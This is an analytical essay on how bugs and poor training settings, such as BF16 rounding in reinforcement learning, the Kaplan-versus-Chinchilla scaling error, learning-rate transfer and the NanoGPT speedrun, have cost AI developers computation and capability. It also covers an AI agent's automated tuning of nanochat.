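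Most developers store numbers in a 16-bit format called BF16, which covers a wide range but is coarse. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. In FP16, an older 16-bit format with a smaller range, the next number is about 1.001. Qi and colleagues found that switching both engines to FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller.

To measure the effect, the researchers collected 1,460 mathematics problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound training method should bring the model close to 100% on problems it can already sometimes solve. With BF16, standard GRPO peaked at 73% in one framework and 84% in another before collapsing. Only one correction kept BF16 training stable, and the model trained with it reached 95% on these problems and 34% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Switching to FP16, which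 took only a few lines of code, gave 99% and 39%.

Khatri and colleagues found a large effect too, on a model with 8 billion parameters. They described the share of problems solved, R, with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before training, C is the computation spent, and C_mid is the computation that yields half of the possible gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises, and A is the ceiling it approaches. Using more precise 32-bit numbers in the network's output layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61.

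A lower ceiling is worse than inefficiency because a developer can't get past it by adding compute. The uncorrected recipe would never reach a score of 0.6 however long it ran, so the correction's compute-equivalent gain at that score is infinite. But the ceiling is extrapolated from comparisons that used only about 4,000 hours of chip time each. And according to Qi and colleagues, earlier work had shown that a more precise output layer was not enough to prevent collapse.

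By the strict definition, BF16 was a bad setting here. Its wide range makes pretraining stable, and developers carried it over to reinforcement learning, where precision matters more. Several groups had noticed the mismatch by 2025, but it was still a problem a year later. *FP8-RL* (2026) calls it a central concern and lists several partial remedies. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) identifies another source of mismatch, where one engine rounds an intermediate result that the other keeps at higher precision. FP16 isn't a universal fix. Qi and colleagues warn that very large models may produce numbers outside its range, and developers who want speed may prefer even coarser formats. Nobody outside the frontier companies knows how much of the mismatch remains in their systems.

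Coarse rounding can also harm training without being noticed. In one run that Wen and colleagues checked, the loss looked normal even though 92% of the sampled parameters that should have changed in a training step kept exactly the same value. The learning rate was 0.000005, and the optimiser they used typically adjusts a parameter by about that much. BF16 numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so a parameter of that size changes only if the adjustment is at least about half that gap, or 0.00006. The typical adjustment is about a twelfth of that, so rounding removes it.

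### A rare crash at OpenAI

All these cases come from open software. The most candid public account of frontier pretraining is a talk about GPT-4.5 that OpenAI recorded in April 2025. Deciphr AI's notes on the talk, *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, quote a speaker as saying, "It is very unlikely that we launch a run and it doesn't have bugs."

One bug made an OpenAI training run crash about once every hundred or thousand steps, while the team was also facing other open problems with seemingly unrelated symptoms. The team voted on the most likely cause, and the right answer got the fewest votes. The bug was in a simple summing function in PyTorch, the open-source library that much AI software depends on. In *GPT-4.5*, Lockwood quotes the explanation that OpenAI mostly ran its own fast code and fell back on PyTorch's in a few corner cases, so it used a path through the library that most people never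 hit. An engineer corrected one line, and the other open problems disappeared too.

The engineers found this bug while the run was under way. The crashes wasted time and money, but it is unclear whether the faulty sums also weakened the model. Other repairs during the run brought a "big performance boost". The speaker seems to have meant speed, since the estimated time to completion had at one point been about two years.

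The talk is direct evidence that frontier training runs contain bugs, but much weaker evidence that those bugs lower capability. It also suggests that a careful team would miss bugs that don't cause crashes. Speakers described watching loss curves and noisy signals all day, and said that about half of the things that looked really bad turned out to be fine. A crash is a clearer signal, yet one speaker said even this one was "very easy to dismiss". If the function had returned slightly wrong sums without crashing, the team would have had far less reason to look for a bug.

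### Faults in serving

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain about poor answers. At first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), this looked like normal variation. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, Anthropic's account of the episode, attributes it to three overlapping bugs:

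| Fault | Introduced | Effect | First fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% at the peak on 31 August | 4 September |
| Misconfigured servers sometimes gave rare tokens a high probability | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | 2 September |
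| A compiler fault sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration | 25–26 August | Poor word choices by Haiku 3.5, and probably by Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 at times | 4 September |

A workaround initially hid the compiler fault. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software occasionally dropped the most probable token, and added the workaround. Engineers removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. This exposed the deeper fault, which was in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The fault came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which was slightly less efficient.

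Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because, the company said, "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Its privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic closed its public incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault appeared.

These repairs only restored the quality users had in July. Fixing a serving fault makes a model better than anyone has seen it only if the fault has been there since release. Such faults exist in open models, which many companies serve with different software. Epoch AI tested several of these models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and found that every model's score depended on the provider. Some providers returned empty or truncated answers, and others allowed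 shorter answers than they advertised. When Epoch AI used Amazon's service through an intermediary, the reasoning effort setting for gpt-oss-120B did not reach the model, so it performed the same at all three levels.

The largest gap Epoch AI mentions comes from the Chinese developer MiniMax, which reported that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench, a test of AI agents, through MiniMax's own interface than through the industry's standard one.

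Some of the variation reflects overloaded providers rather than lost capability, because Epoch AI counted a request as a wrong answer if the provider kept refusing it. But providers did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, a newer model, than with the established Qwen3, and Epoch AI notes that bugs around new releases usually disappear over time. An outsider who tests a new model in its first weeks may therefore underestimate it and later mistake a bug fix for an improvement in the model itself.

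### Which bugs cost capability

Among the training bugs here, only the rounding mismatch in reinforcement learning caused a large measured loss of capability, and the evidence comes from fairly small models. The length bias mostly wasted computation, and OpenAI's crashes wasted time. The gradient-accumulation bug changed the parameters slightly, with no known effect on what models could do. Serving faults gave users worse answers but did not change the trained models.

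The rounding mismatch, the most harmful of these bugs, made training runs collapse, and several groups were working on it within about a year of the first reasoning models. The gradient-accumulation bug survived for three years after it was first discovered, perhaps because it did so little damage. If developers generally find the more harmful bugs sooner, the ones that remain should be mostly small.

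That inference is shaky because the list contains only bugs that were found, usually after something had visibly gone wrong. A bug that wasted the same share of computation in every run would not have caused a crash or an unusual loss curve. Amazon's search is less open to this objection because it compared each part of the software with a trusted reference whether or not anything seemed wrong, and more than half of the bugs it found were silent. But Wen and colleagues set out to find bugs, not to measure how each one affects a finished model. Measuring the effect of the 32 silent bugs would require training the same model with and without them and comparing the results.

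## The model-size error of 2020 and its correction

One well-known bad setting was the scaling rule that made the largest language models of 2020 to 2022 too big for the amount of text they were trained on. When DeepMind corrected the rule, it published results that let outsiders estimate how much computation the old one had wasted.

### The rule and the models that followed it

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, studied how a developer with a larger budget should divide it between a bigger model and more text. The team, at OpenAI, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and extrapolated from the results:

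best N is proportional to C^0.73

best D is proportional to C^0.27

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended that a developer with ten times the computation make the model about 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. It suggested that big models "may be more important than big data."

GPT-3 appeared four months later. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) explain that they used this analysis when they chose to train much larger models on far fewer tokens than was typical. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Following the rule literally would have meant an even larger model, with at least 300 billion parameters. When OpenAI discovered a bug in the software meant to remove test questions from the training data, it did not retrain GPT-3 because doing so would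 have cost too much.

Other developers made their models bigger but kept the amount of text about the same. Jurassic-1 had 178 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports that DeepMind trained its 280-billion-parameter model Gopher and five smaller models on 300 billion tokens each, which was only 12.8% of the text it had already collected.

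Following the rule also made its error hard to notice. The rule underestimated how much extra text helps, so developers who followed it added little and rarely saw the effect of adding more.

The original paper contained one clue to the error. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their laws contradicted each other at large scale, because the loss predicted from computation would eventually fall below the lowest loss the other law allowed for the amount of text used. They put the crossing point at about 8.6 × 10^23 operations, give or take a factor of ten, and thought it was still many orders of magnitude away. They expected their laws to break down by that point, and speculated that models might then have learned all the reliable information in text. Training GPT-3 took 3.15 × 10^23 operations, more than a third of that amount, and training Megatron-Turing NLG took almost exactly 8.6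 × 10^23. Elsewhere in the paper, Kaplan and colleagues came closer to the real problem when they warned that they might have failed to tune a hyperparameter with an important effect on scaling.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Gopher, used three methods to estimate the best balance between model size and amount of training text for a given compute budget. First, they trained models of each size for four lengths of time and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each budget. Second, they fixed nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations, and varied the model's size within each. Third, they fitted the loss formula. The three methods estimated that the best model size grows as compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, respectively, compared with 0.73 in Kaplan and colleagues' estimate.

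They then compared the two rules directly at 10^21 operations. The old rule gave a model of about 4.7 billion parameters and the new one a model of about 2.8 billion, and the smaller model did better. But the error mattered little at this scale. According to the refitted formula, the larger model used only about 1.1 times as much computation as it needed, and its loss of 2.3 was about 0.009 too high. A developer who ran this test without expecting a difference could easily have mistaken the gap for noise.

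For Gopher's budget, almost 200 times larger than that of their biggest experiments, the researchers predicted that the best model would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They trained one with 70 billion on 1.4 trillion tokens and called it Chinchilla. It used about the same amount of computation as Gopher and did better on nearly everything:

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
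| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions, factual questions answered from memory | 28.2% | 35.5% |
| LAMBADA, the last word of a passage | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| HellaSwag, common sense | 79.2% | 80.8% |

Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, but its overall improvement was surprisingly large. In 2021, a group of 73 forecasters had predicted that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla passed the second figure in March 2022. Its 7.6-point lead over Gopher was more than the forecasters had expected from a year of progress. However, Gopher had already beaten their forecast for 2022, so they were underestimating the trend even before Chinchilla.

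Chinchilla was also four times smaller, which greatly reduced the computation needed to serve and fine-tune it. A compute-equivalent gain counts only training computation, so it leaves out this benefit.

DeepMind corrected other things besides model size when it trained Chinchilla, so the comparison with Gopher doesn't isolate the effect of size. It used a better optimiser, AdamW, and a slightly different tokenizer that helped with mathematics and chemistry. It also stored a more precise copy of the parameters. Rae and colleagues had stored Gopher's parameters in the low-precision BF16 format and later found that this lost some performance. When Hoffmann and colleagues tested the optimiser and precision changes on a 680-million-parameter model, the new set-up clearly outperformed the old one.

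A rough calculation suggests that these changes mattered at full size too. The refitted formula predicts a total loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, a fall of 1.3%. On a test set of web pages, the measured loss per byte fell by 3.5%, from 0.691 to 0.667. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the formula predicts loss on different text and Chinchilla may have seen more of the test pages during training. Still, crediting the whole improvement to model size would be a mistake.

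### Where the old rule went wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule had caused the error. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, and a model reaches its lowest loss if the rate nears its minimum just as training ends. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for all their runs and measured losses partway through, when the rate was still high. Those losses were higher than a properly scheduled short run would have reached, which could have distorted the rule.

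In 2024, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation and found that it was mostly wrong. They reproduced the 2020 method on models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, then changed one thing at a time, using more than 900 training runs altogether. After each change they fitted the exponent again and calculated the best model size for Chinchilla's budget:

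| Change | Exponent for model size | Best size at Chinchilla's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 method | 0.835 | about 3 trillion |
| Count the last layer | 0.706 | 787 billion |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.602 | 292 billion |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 183 billion |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, with no decay | 0.497 | 77 billion |

The starting exponent is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88 and then adjusted it for their batch size.

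The last layer of a language model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of their counts, partly because they got cleaner trends without the parameters tied to the vocabulary. This understated the computation by roughly 10% for the larger models in the new experiments and by roughly 90% for the smallest. The small models therefore looked much smaller than they were, and the best model size seemed to grow faster with the compute budget than it did.

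**Warm-up** is the period at the start of a run when the learning rate rises from near zero. The 2020 method used 3,000 steps for every model, or about 1.6 billion tokens. For small models this was at least as long as an ideal run should have been, so they needed extra text just to finish the warm-up. Larger computing budgets then seemed to need little additional text, so spending the extra computation on model size looked best. Porian and colleagues fixed this by setting the number of warm-up tokens equal to the model's number of parameters.

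The optimiser settings were also wrong for small models. Every run used batches of about 524,000 tokens, so the best small runs lasted only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size and learning rate separately for each model size. They also had to raise β2, which controls how long the optimiser averages over past steps, because its usual value worked badly with small batches.

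Matching the learning-rate decay to each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended, moved the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571. With well-tuned optimiser settings, a constant learning rate gave 0.497, almost exactly the Chinchilla exponent. Decay still lowers the loss considerably, even in the larger runs, but its absence did not cause the error. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still gives the earlier explanation, that the old rule came from measurements taken too early in training.

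*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) offers a competing explanation, based on a simulation in which 20 small models obey the Chinchilla formula exactly. Leaving out the parameters tied to the vocabulary, as Kaplan and colleagues did, gives a fitted exponent close to 0.73 even though nothing is wrong with the training. Porian and colleagues agree that the counting mattered, but point out that this explanation omits the warm-up problem and reproduces only the adjusted exponent. In both explanations, the errors were largest in the smallest models, which changed the slope of the line that developers extended to the largest models.

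A long warm-up and poor optimiser settings each raised the loss of the smallest models by up to 0.5 but barely affected the larger ones. They would have done little direct damage to a model the size of GPT-3. The harm came through the rule for choosing model size, because developers used small, badly tuned runs to decide how large to make big models.

The curve of loss against computation did not reveal the mistake either. The 2020 method overstated the small models' losses and understated their computation. These two errors almost cancelled, so the original curve nearly matches the fully corrected one. Only the corrected runs followed a trend that accurately predicted the loss of larger runs, which was a better clue to the mistake.

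Finding the right exponent took about 3.6 × 10^20 operations for the optimiser tuning and one set of scaling experiments together, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Porian and colleagues think a much smaller tuning effort would have been enough, but they had the advantage of knowing which answer they were looking for, which nobody knew in 2020.

### Mistakes in the correction

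The Chinchilla study had errors of its own. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted its formula in 2024. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered it from a chart by reading the position and colour of each point. The published constants fitted these points badly for two reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues had set their fitting program to average the prediction errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made it stop before it found the best constants. They had also rounded one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published text, which alone inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical data set.

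The early stop also explains why the study's margins of error were far too narrow. The study put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455, a range that would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the researchers had fewer than 500. The original team confirmed the mistake.

With the faulty constants, the best ratio at Chinchilla's scale is about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind trained Chinchilla with 20. By the refitted formula, a developer with Gopher's budget who used 70 would need about 17% more computation than necessary, so following the mistake wasted fairly little. But Besiroglu and colleagues list studies of serving costs and carbon emissions that relied on the faulty constants, as well as several of Epoch AI's own forecasts.

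The ratio of 20 has held up well. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) reports that it is also nearly optimal on the Pile, a different collection of text. Schaeffer and colleagues, who had found that the study's parameter counts were ambiguous, deliberately distorted the counts to test how much error the result could tolerate. Multiplying every count by the same factor changes the best ratio but leaves it nearly constant as budgets grow. Adding the same number to every count does more harm. It changes the counts of small models proportionally more than those of large ones, so the best ratio rises or falls with the budget. Leaving out the parameters tied to the vocabulary, as the 2020 study did, is an error of roughly this kind. The researchers conclude that the advice still holds under fairly large errors.

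The best ratio of tokens to parameters can vary, though. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which found that model size and the amount of training text should still grow roughly together, but that the ratio should be lower when the text is better.

### What the error cost

The refitted formula gives the amount of computation that GPT-3 wasted. First, put its 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens into the two penalties:

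size penalty = 482.01/(1.75 × 10^11)^0.3478 = 0.0593

data penalty = 2085.43/(3 × 10^11)^0.3658 = 0.1321

The reducible loss is their sum, 0.1913. More than two thirds of it comes from the shortage of text. At the best mix, 0.3478 times the size penalty equals 0.3658 times the data penalty, so the size penalty should be 51.3% of the total. The cheapest model with the same loss therefore has a size penalty of 0.0981 and a data penalty of 0.0933. Solving for its size and training text gives:

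N = (482.01/0.0981)^(1/0.3478) = 41 billion parameters

D = (2085.43/0.0933)^(1/0.3658) = 777 billion tokens

Training takes 6ND operations, which is 1.92 × 10^23 for this model and 3.15 × 10^23 for GPT-3. OpenAI thus used 1.64 times as much computation as it needed. The same steps give the figures for the other models:

| Model | Reducible loss | Cheapest model with the same loss | Computation used, as a multiple of what was needed |
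|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.191 | 41 billion parameters, 777 billion tokens | 1.64 |
| Gopher | 0.182 | 47 billion parameters, 885 billion tokens | 2.01 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 0.178 | 51 billion parameters, 953 billion tokens | 2.95 |

These are estimates, since the formula is based on models with at most about 16 billion parameters. They also depend heavily on the constants. The original, faulty constants, even unrounded, give 2.4 for GPT-3 and 3.1 for Gopher. Anyone who used them would therefore have overestimated the value of the correction by about half because of a mistake in a fitting program.

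The error had only a factor-of-two effect, even though Gopher was about four times too large for its budget, because loss changes slowly around the best size. Kaplan and colleagues had calculated in 2020 that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more computation. This limits the damage from a wrong size but also makes the mistake harder to spot.

If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the correction was worth about two and a half months of progress for a model like GPT-3 and three and a half for one like Gopher. Progress may have been faster or slower in 2022, and these figures leave out lower serving costs. Even so, correcting an error that much of the field had shared for two years was worth only a few months of progress in training efficiency.

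The error would have wasted a growing share of computation if nobody had corrected it. Under the old rule, the amount of training text grows only as C^0.27, where C is the training computation, so the data penalty shrinks as C^(−0.27 × 0.3658), or C^(−0.099). With the best mix, it shrinks as C^(−0.178). According to the formula, if developers had kept scaling up from GPT-3 with the 2020 exponents, they would have used 2.7 times the necessary computation at ten times GPT-3's budget, 4.9 times at a hundred times the budget and 10 times at a thousand. The correction therefore matters more at larger scales. It made almost no difference in the test at 10^21 operations, was worth about a doubling of computation for Gopher, and would be worth far more today.

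For the three models in the table, the error wasted between about 40% and two thirds of the training computation, so it supports the argument for a sudden jump better than any of the bugs in the previous section. But correcting it took hundreds of smaller training runs and a new pretraining run that used as much computation as Gopher's.

It is less clear who knew about the error before DeepMind published its results in March 2022. About four months later, a commenter on an online forum wrote that, as far as they understood, all the major AI laboratories had already worked out the Chinchilla results themselves. The commenter thought that, without the publication, only younger or less well-connected companies might have needed a couple of months of staff time to run the experiments. But another commenter claimed that Google had wasted $9 million of the $12 million it spent on training PaLM,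 a 540-billion-parameter model, because its sister company DeepMind hadn't shared the finding. That amount is probably too high. It implies that Google spent four times what it needed to, whereas the formula gives a factor of 2.95 for Megatron-Turing NLG, which was about as large as PaLM and trained on less text.

Neither commenter offered much evidence. If the first was right, some developers had corrected a mistake while outsiders still trusted the old rule, and the fix helped about as much as doubling their computation.

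## Gains from better tuning

The 2020 scaling rule covered only two settings, model size and the amount of training text, but a training run has dozens of others. If retuning those often made models much better, that would support the second premise of the argument for a jump, that uncorrected mistakes greatly reduce capability.

### Old designs, retuned

In 2018, Google released BERT, a language model that learned by filling in missing words. Other groups soon published designs that beat it. In 2019, researchers at Facebook and the University of Washington kept BERT's design almost unchanged but retrained it for longer, on more text and with larger batches. They also dropped one of BERT's two training tasks, which turned out not to help. Their model, RoBERTa, matched or beat every model published since BERT, and they concluded that Google had undertrained the original.

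Some of the improvement came from more training, though. The final RoBERTa processed about 16 times as many passages as BERT. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT scored 86.6% and RoBERTa 90.2%. A version of RoBERTa that used only BERT's original text scored 89.0%, but it still processed over three times as many passages as BERT. Google could probably have achieved some of the gain with its original computing budget, but it's hard to say how much.

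Retuning also helped ResNet, an image-recognition design from 2015. In 2021, a Google team retrained a 200-layer ResNet with newer methods and raised its accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test, from 79.0% to 82.2% without changing the network. Two small changes to the design added another 1.2 points. Much of the gap between ResNet and newer designs had come from differences in training.

Some of the newer methods didn't exist in 2015, so by the strict definition they were inventions. But 1.5 of the 3.2 points came from reducing weight decay, an old setting that pulls parameters towards zero to stop a network from memorising its data. The old value had been reasonable with the old methods, but it became too strong once the team had added other safeguards against memorising. Changing one part of a training recipe can therefore turn a good setting elsewhere into a bad one.

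### Why the best learning rate depends on size

Enlarging a model can also spoil a good setting. Metz's image classifiers, for example, needed lower learning rates as they got wider. The reason is fairly simple. In a network of width n, each artificial neuron in a middle layer computes a weighted sum of n inputs:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose the inputs have a typical size of 1. Programmers usually start the weights at random values with a typical size of 1/√n, so each of the n terms that add up to z also has a typical size of 1/√n. Positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the sum is only about √n times as large as one term, and z starts with a size of about 1 at any width.

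Training then changes every weight. With Adam, the most common optimiser, the size of each change depends mainly on the learning rate η and hardly at all on the width. And these changes don't cancel, because the training program chooses each one to push z in the same direction. They add up:

change in z ≈ η × n

At the same learning rate, a network 16 times as wide changes its outputs 16 times as much in a single step. A rate that suited the narrow network may therefore make the wide one unstable. To keep this change constant, a developer has to reduce the learning rate by the same factor that the width grows.

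Lowering one rate for the whole network would create a new problem. The embedding layer, the table that converts tokens into numbers, looks up one row at a time and doesn't add up n terms, so its rate shouldn't fall. Maximal update parametrization, or μP, which the researchers Greg Yang and Edward Hu published in 2020, is a set of rules that scale each type of layer separately. Graphcore Research's *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, a review of a later paper with the same title, sets out how the rules depend on width when training uses Adam:

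| Layer | Size of starting weights | Size of each change |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | constant | constant |
| Middle layers | proportional to 1/√n | proportional to 1/n |
| Output | proportional to 1/n | proportional to 1/n |

With these rules, a developer can find the best learning rate on a small, cheap model and transfer it to a large one. If 0.008 is best for the middle layers at width 256, then 0.0005 should be best at width 4,096.

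In 2022, a team from Microsoft and OpenAI retuned the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They searched for good training settings on a model of about 40 million parameters, then used the best ones to train the full-size model. The search took 7% as much computation as the final training run. The retuned model beat OpenAI's original model of that size and did about as well as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI had trained both originals on the same amount of text, so the larger one had used about twice the computation.

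This comes close to measuring how much a frontier developer loses through bad settings, but the two models differed in more than their tuning. The tuned model used a different type of attention from the original and more precise numbers. The team retrained the original as a check, but mistakenly gave the copy the old type of attention and noticed only after finishing all the experiments. Tuning may therefore account for only part of the twofold gain.

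Later work simplified the rules but did not fully settle them. The paper that Graphcore Research reviews compared four sets of rules, including μP and the standard starting weights. With the standard weights, the same base learning rate stayed close to the best one as the width grew by a factor of 128, provided that each layer's rate followed the right rule. This suggests that layer-by-layer learning rates matter more than μP's starting weights.

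Two of the four sets seemed to get worse with scale because of epsilon, a constant that few people tune. Adam divides each adjustment by its recent typical size plus epsilon, a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In a large network, the adjustment signals can become so small that epsilon is no longer negligible. The researchers fixed this by making epsilon smaller, among other methods.

Graphcore's version, u-μP, lets developers tune settings one at a time, while some settings in the original μP affected each other. It also scales the embedding layer's learning rate in proportion to 1/√n, which none of the four sets of rules does. In 2024, more than three years after μP appeared, specialists were still proposing different rules for the learning rate, one of the most basic settings in training.

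### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best public record of repeated correction is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and must reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. That loss is equivalent to picking each token from about 27 equally likely options. Anyone can submit faster code, and each record builds on the one before.

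The first 77 speedrun records, set by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, classified these records with the help of an AI model. Ideas imported from papers or software libraries accounted for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work for 3.0, and ideas invented for the speedrun for 1.6. METR also judged how obvious each idea was. Shallow changes, such as adjusting a setting or updating a library, and moderate ones, which took some expertise, together accounted for a factor of about 21, and deeper changes for the remaining factor of about 1.5.

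Not all of the 6.7-fold speedup came from fixing mistakes in the starting code. That code deliberately imitated GPT-2, a model from 2019, so it left out some ideas that had been available for years, such as rotary embeddings, a better way to represent word order that dates from 2021. Another record gained 30% by adopting FlexAttention, which had just come out. The contest also measures time rather than computation, so a record can come from making the chips do the same arithmetic faster. METR cites two analyses of the progress since OpenAI trained the original GPT-2 in 2019. Both estimated that the computation needed to match it had fallen by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year.

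The changes that look most like corrected settings saved a lot of time at first and little later. According to the contest's list of records, as reproduced by Trendshift, a tuned learning rate and rotary embeddings cut the training time from 45 to 31.4 minutes within nine days. By January 2025, contributors had cut it to about 3 minutes. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists every record since then, and three of them came almost entirely from a changed setting. Training time fell 4.8% with a tighter limit on how extreme the model's token scores can get, 2.0% with a smaller batch and 1.2% with different starting weights in the attention layers, or about 8% in total.

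One bug also survived for months in this heavily inspected code. Station, an AI system built by Dualverse AI, discovered that the compiled program had been silently ignoring a setting called window_size. The bug doesn't seem to have mattered much, since Station's record saved only 1.3% altogether, even though it also raised the minimum learning rate and started training on shorter texts.

Progress slowed abruptly after the early records. The time stayed near 3 minutes until July 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, even though contributors later found plenty to improve. In a later analysis, METR estimated the human effort behind the records from interviews with two prolific contributors and an AI model's judgement of each code change. Each 1% of speed-up cost roughly $200 of labour up to about record 19 and about $2,500 afterwards, and no single later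 record up to April 2026 gained more than 8%. The effort needed then stopped rising, with a 1% gain taking about 16 hours of work both when the time was 3 minutes and when it was 1.5. The contributors said that most of those hours went into ideas that failed.

In 2026, the speedrun had its first sudden jumps, mainly from new methods. One bundle of changes, including a different optimiser and a large table of common word sequences, cut the time from 67.6 to 39.9 seconds. Brunborg then cut it to 6.7 seconds by using the CPUs, which had been mostly idle while the H100s worked, to look up which tokens had followed the same words elsewhere in 37 billion tokens of text. The model received the most common of these tokens as hints and learned how much weight to give them.

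That one idea sped up training about sixfold, slightly more than all the other records since January 2025 combined. It probably adds less to a model's abilities than one might expect from that figure, because the hints help with phrases and passages that occur elsewhere in the text. Still, the contest's small, regular gains until spring 2026 gave no reason to expect such a jump, and two years of public corrections had not exhausted the larger supply of undiscovered methods.

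### Oversights that an agent found

Andrej Karpathy maintains a similar project, *nanochat*, with a larger model. The goal is to match the full-size GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests as quickly as possible, again on eight H100s. A user chooses only the number of layers, and the program calculates all the other settings "automatically in an optimal way". In March 2026, Karpathy let an AI agent look for improvements through a process he calls autoresearch. The agent edits the training code, trains a small model for five minutes, keeps the change if the loss falls, reverses it if not, and starts again.

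Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Blockchain News' *Karpathy’s Autoresearch Boosts Nanochat Training* gives Karpathy's list of the main ones:

- The code normalised two of the signals inside attention but lacked a multiplier to scale them up again. Adding one made attention sharper.
- Some of the parameters, the value embeddings, had no regularisation, which is a way to discourage memorising.
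- Some layers could look back over too little text.
- The settings that control how long the AdamW optimiser averages over past steps were wrong.
- The schedule for weight decay and the starting weights needed tuning.

Most of these are bad settings, and the missing multiplier and missing regularisation are close to bugs. Karpathy had tuned the code by hand for months without noticing them. The agent found the changes on a model with 12 layers, and they also worked on one with 24. The project's own record, nanochat's *Leaderboard*, confirms the effect on the larger model and shows how it compares with the improvements people had made:

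| Date in 2026 | Hours needed | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | Starting point |
| 2 February | 2.91 | Coarser 8-bit numbers, which make each step slightly worse but much faster |
| 5 February | 2.76 | Batch twice as large |
| 3 March | 2.02 | Better training text |
| 9 March | 1.80 | The agent's changes |

The agent cut the time by 11%, equivalent to using 1.12 times the computation, or about 18 days of progress at Epoch AI's tenfold annual rate. The gain came from about 20 changes, worth roughly half a percent each on average. An earlier switch to better text had been worth a factor of 1.37, more than all these changes combined. Karpathy then told the agent to take ideas from the NanoGPT speedrun, and a second round brought the time down to 1.65 hours.

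In *Auto-research*, adlrocha notes that a few of the gains from one session did not appear in the next, and that hundreds of experiments scored on the same text can produce changes that help only on that text. Random variation between runs also makes the effects of small fixes hard to see. When Karpathy ran identical training seven times before the agent's changes, the test scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, a range that includes the 0.2565 needed to match GPT-2. Shuffling the order of the training files changed the result, and the default order was one of the worse ones. A developer who judged each fix by a single run would miss most fixes worth half a percent.

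Critics told Karpathy that autoresearch was little more than AutoML, the automated search for settings and designs that large companies have used for years. Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker because they couldn't write arbitrary code or learn from previous experiments. The criticism matters more than the answer for estimating the hidden overhang, because if large companies have run such searches for years, they may already have made the easy corrections that Karpathy's agent found.

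### The expenditure horizon

METR tried to measure how much AI agents could still improve code that people had already tuned thoroughly. It proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent improves a program exactly as much as a human expert would for the same money. Agents tend to make quick progress and then level off, while people improve the speedrun at a steady rate, so spending on an agent yields more improvement only when the budget is below the horizon.

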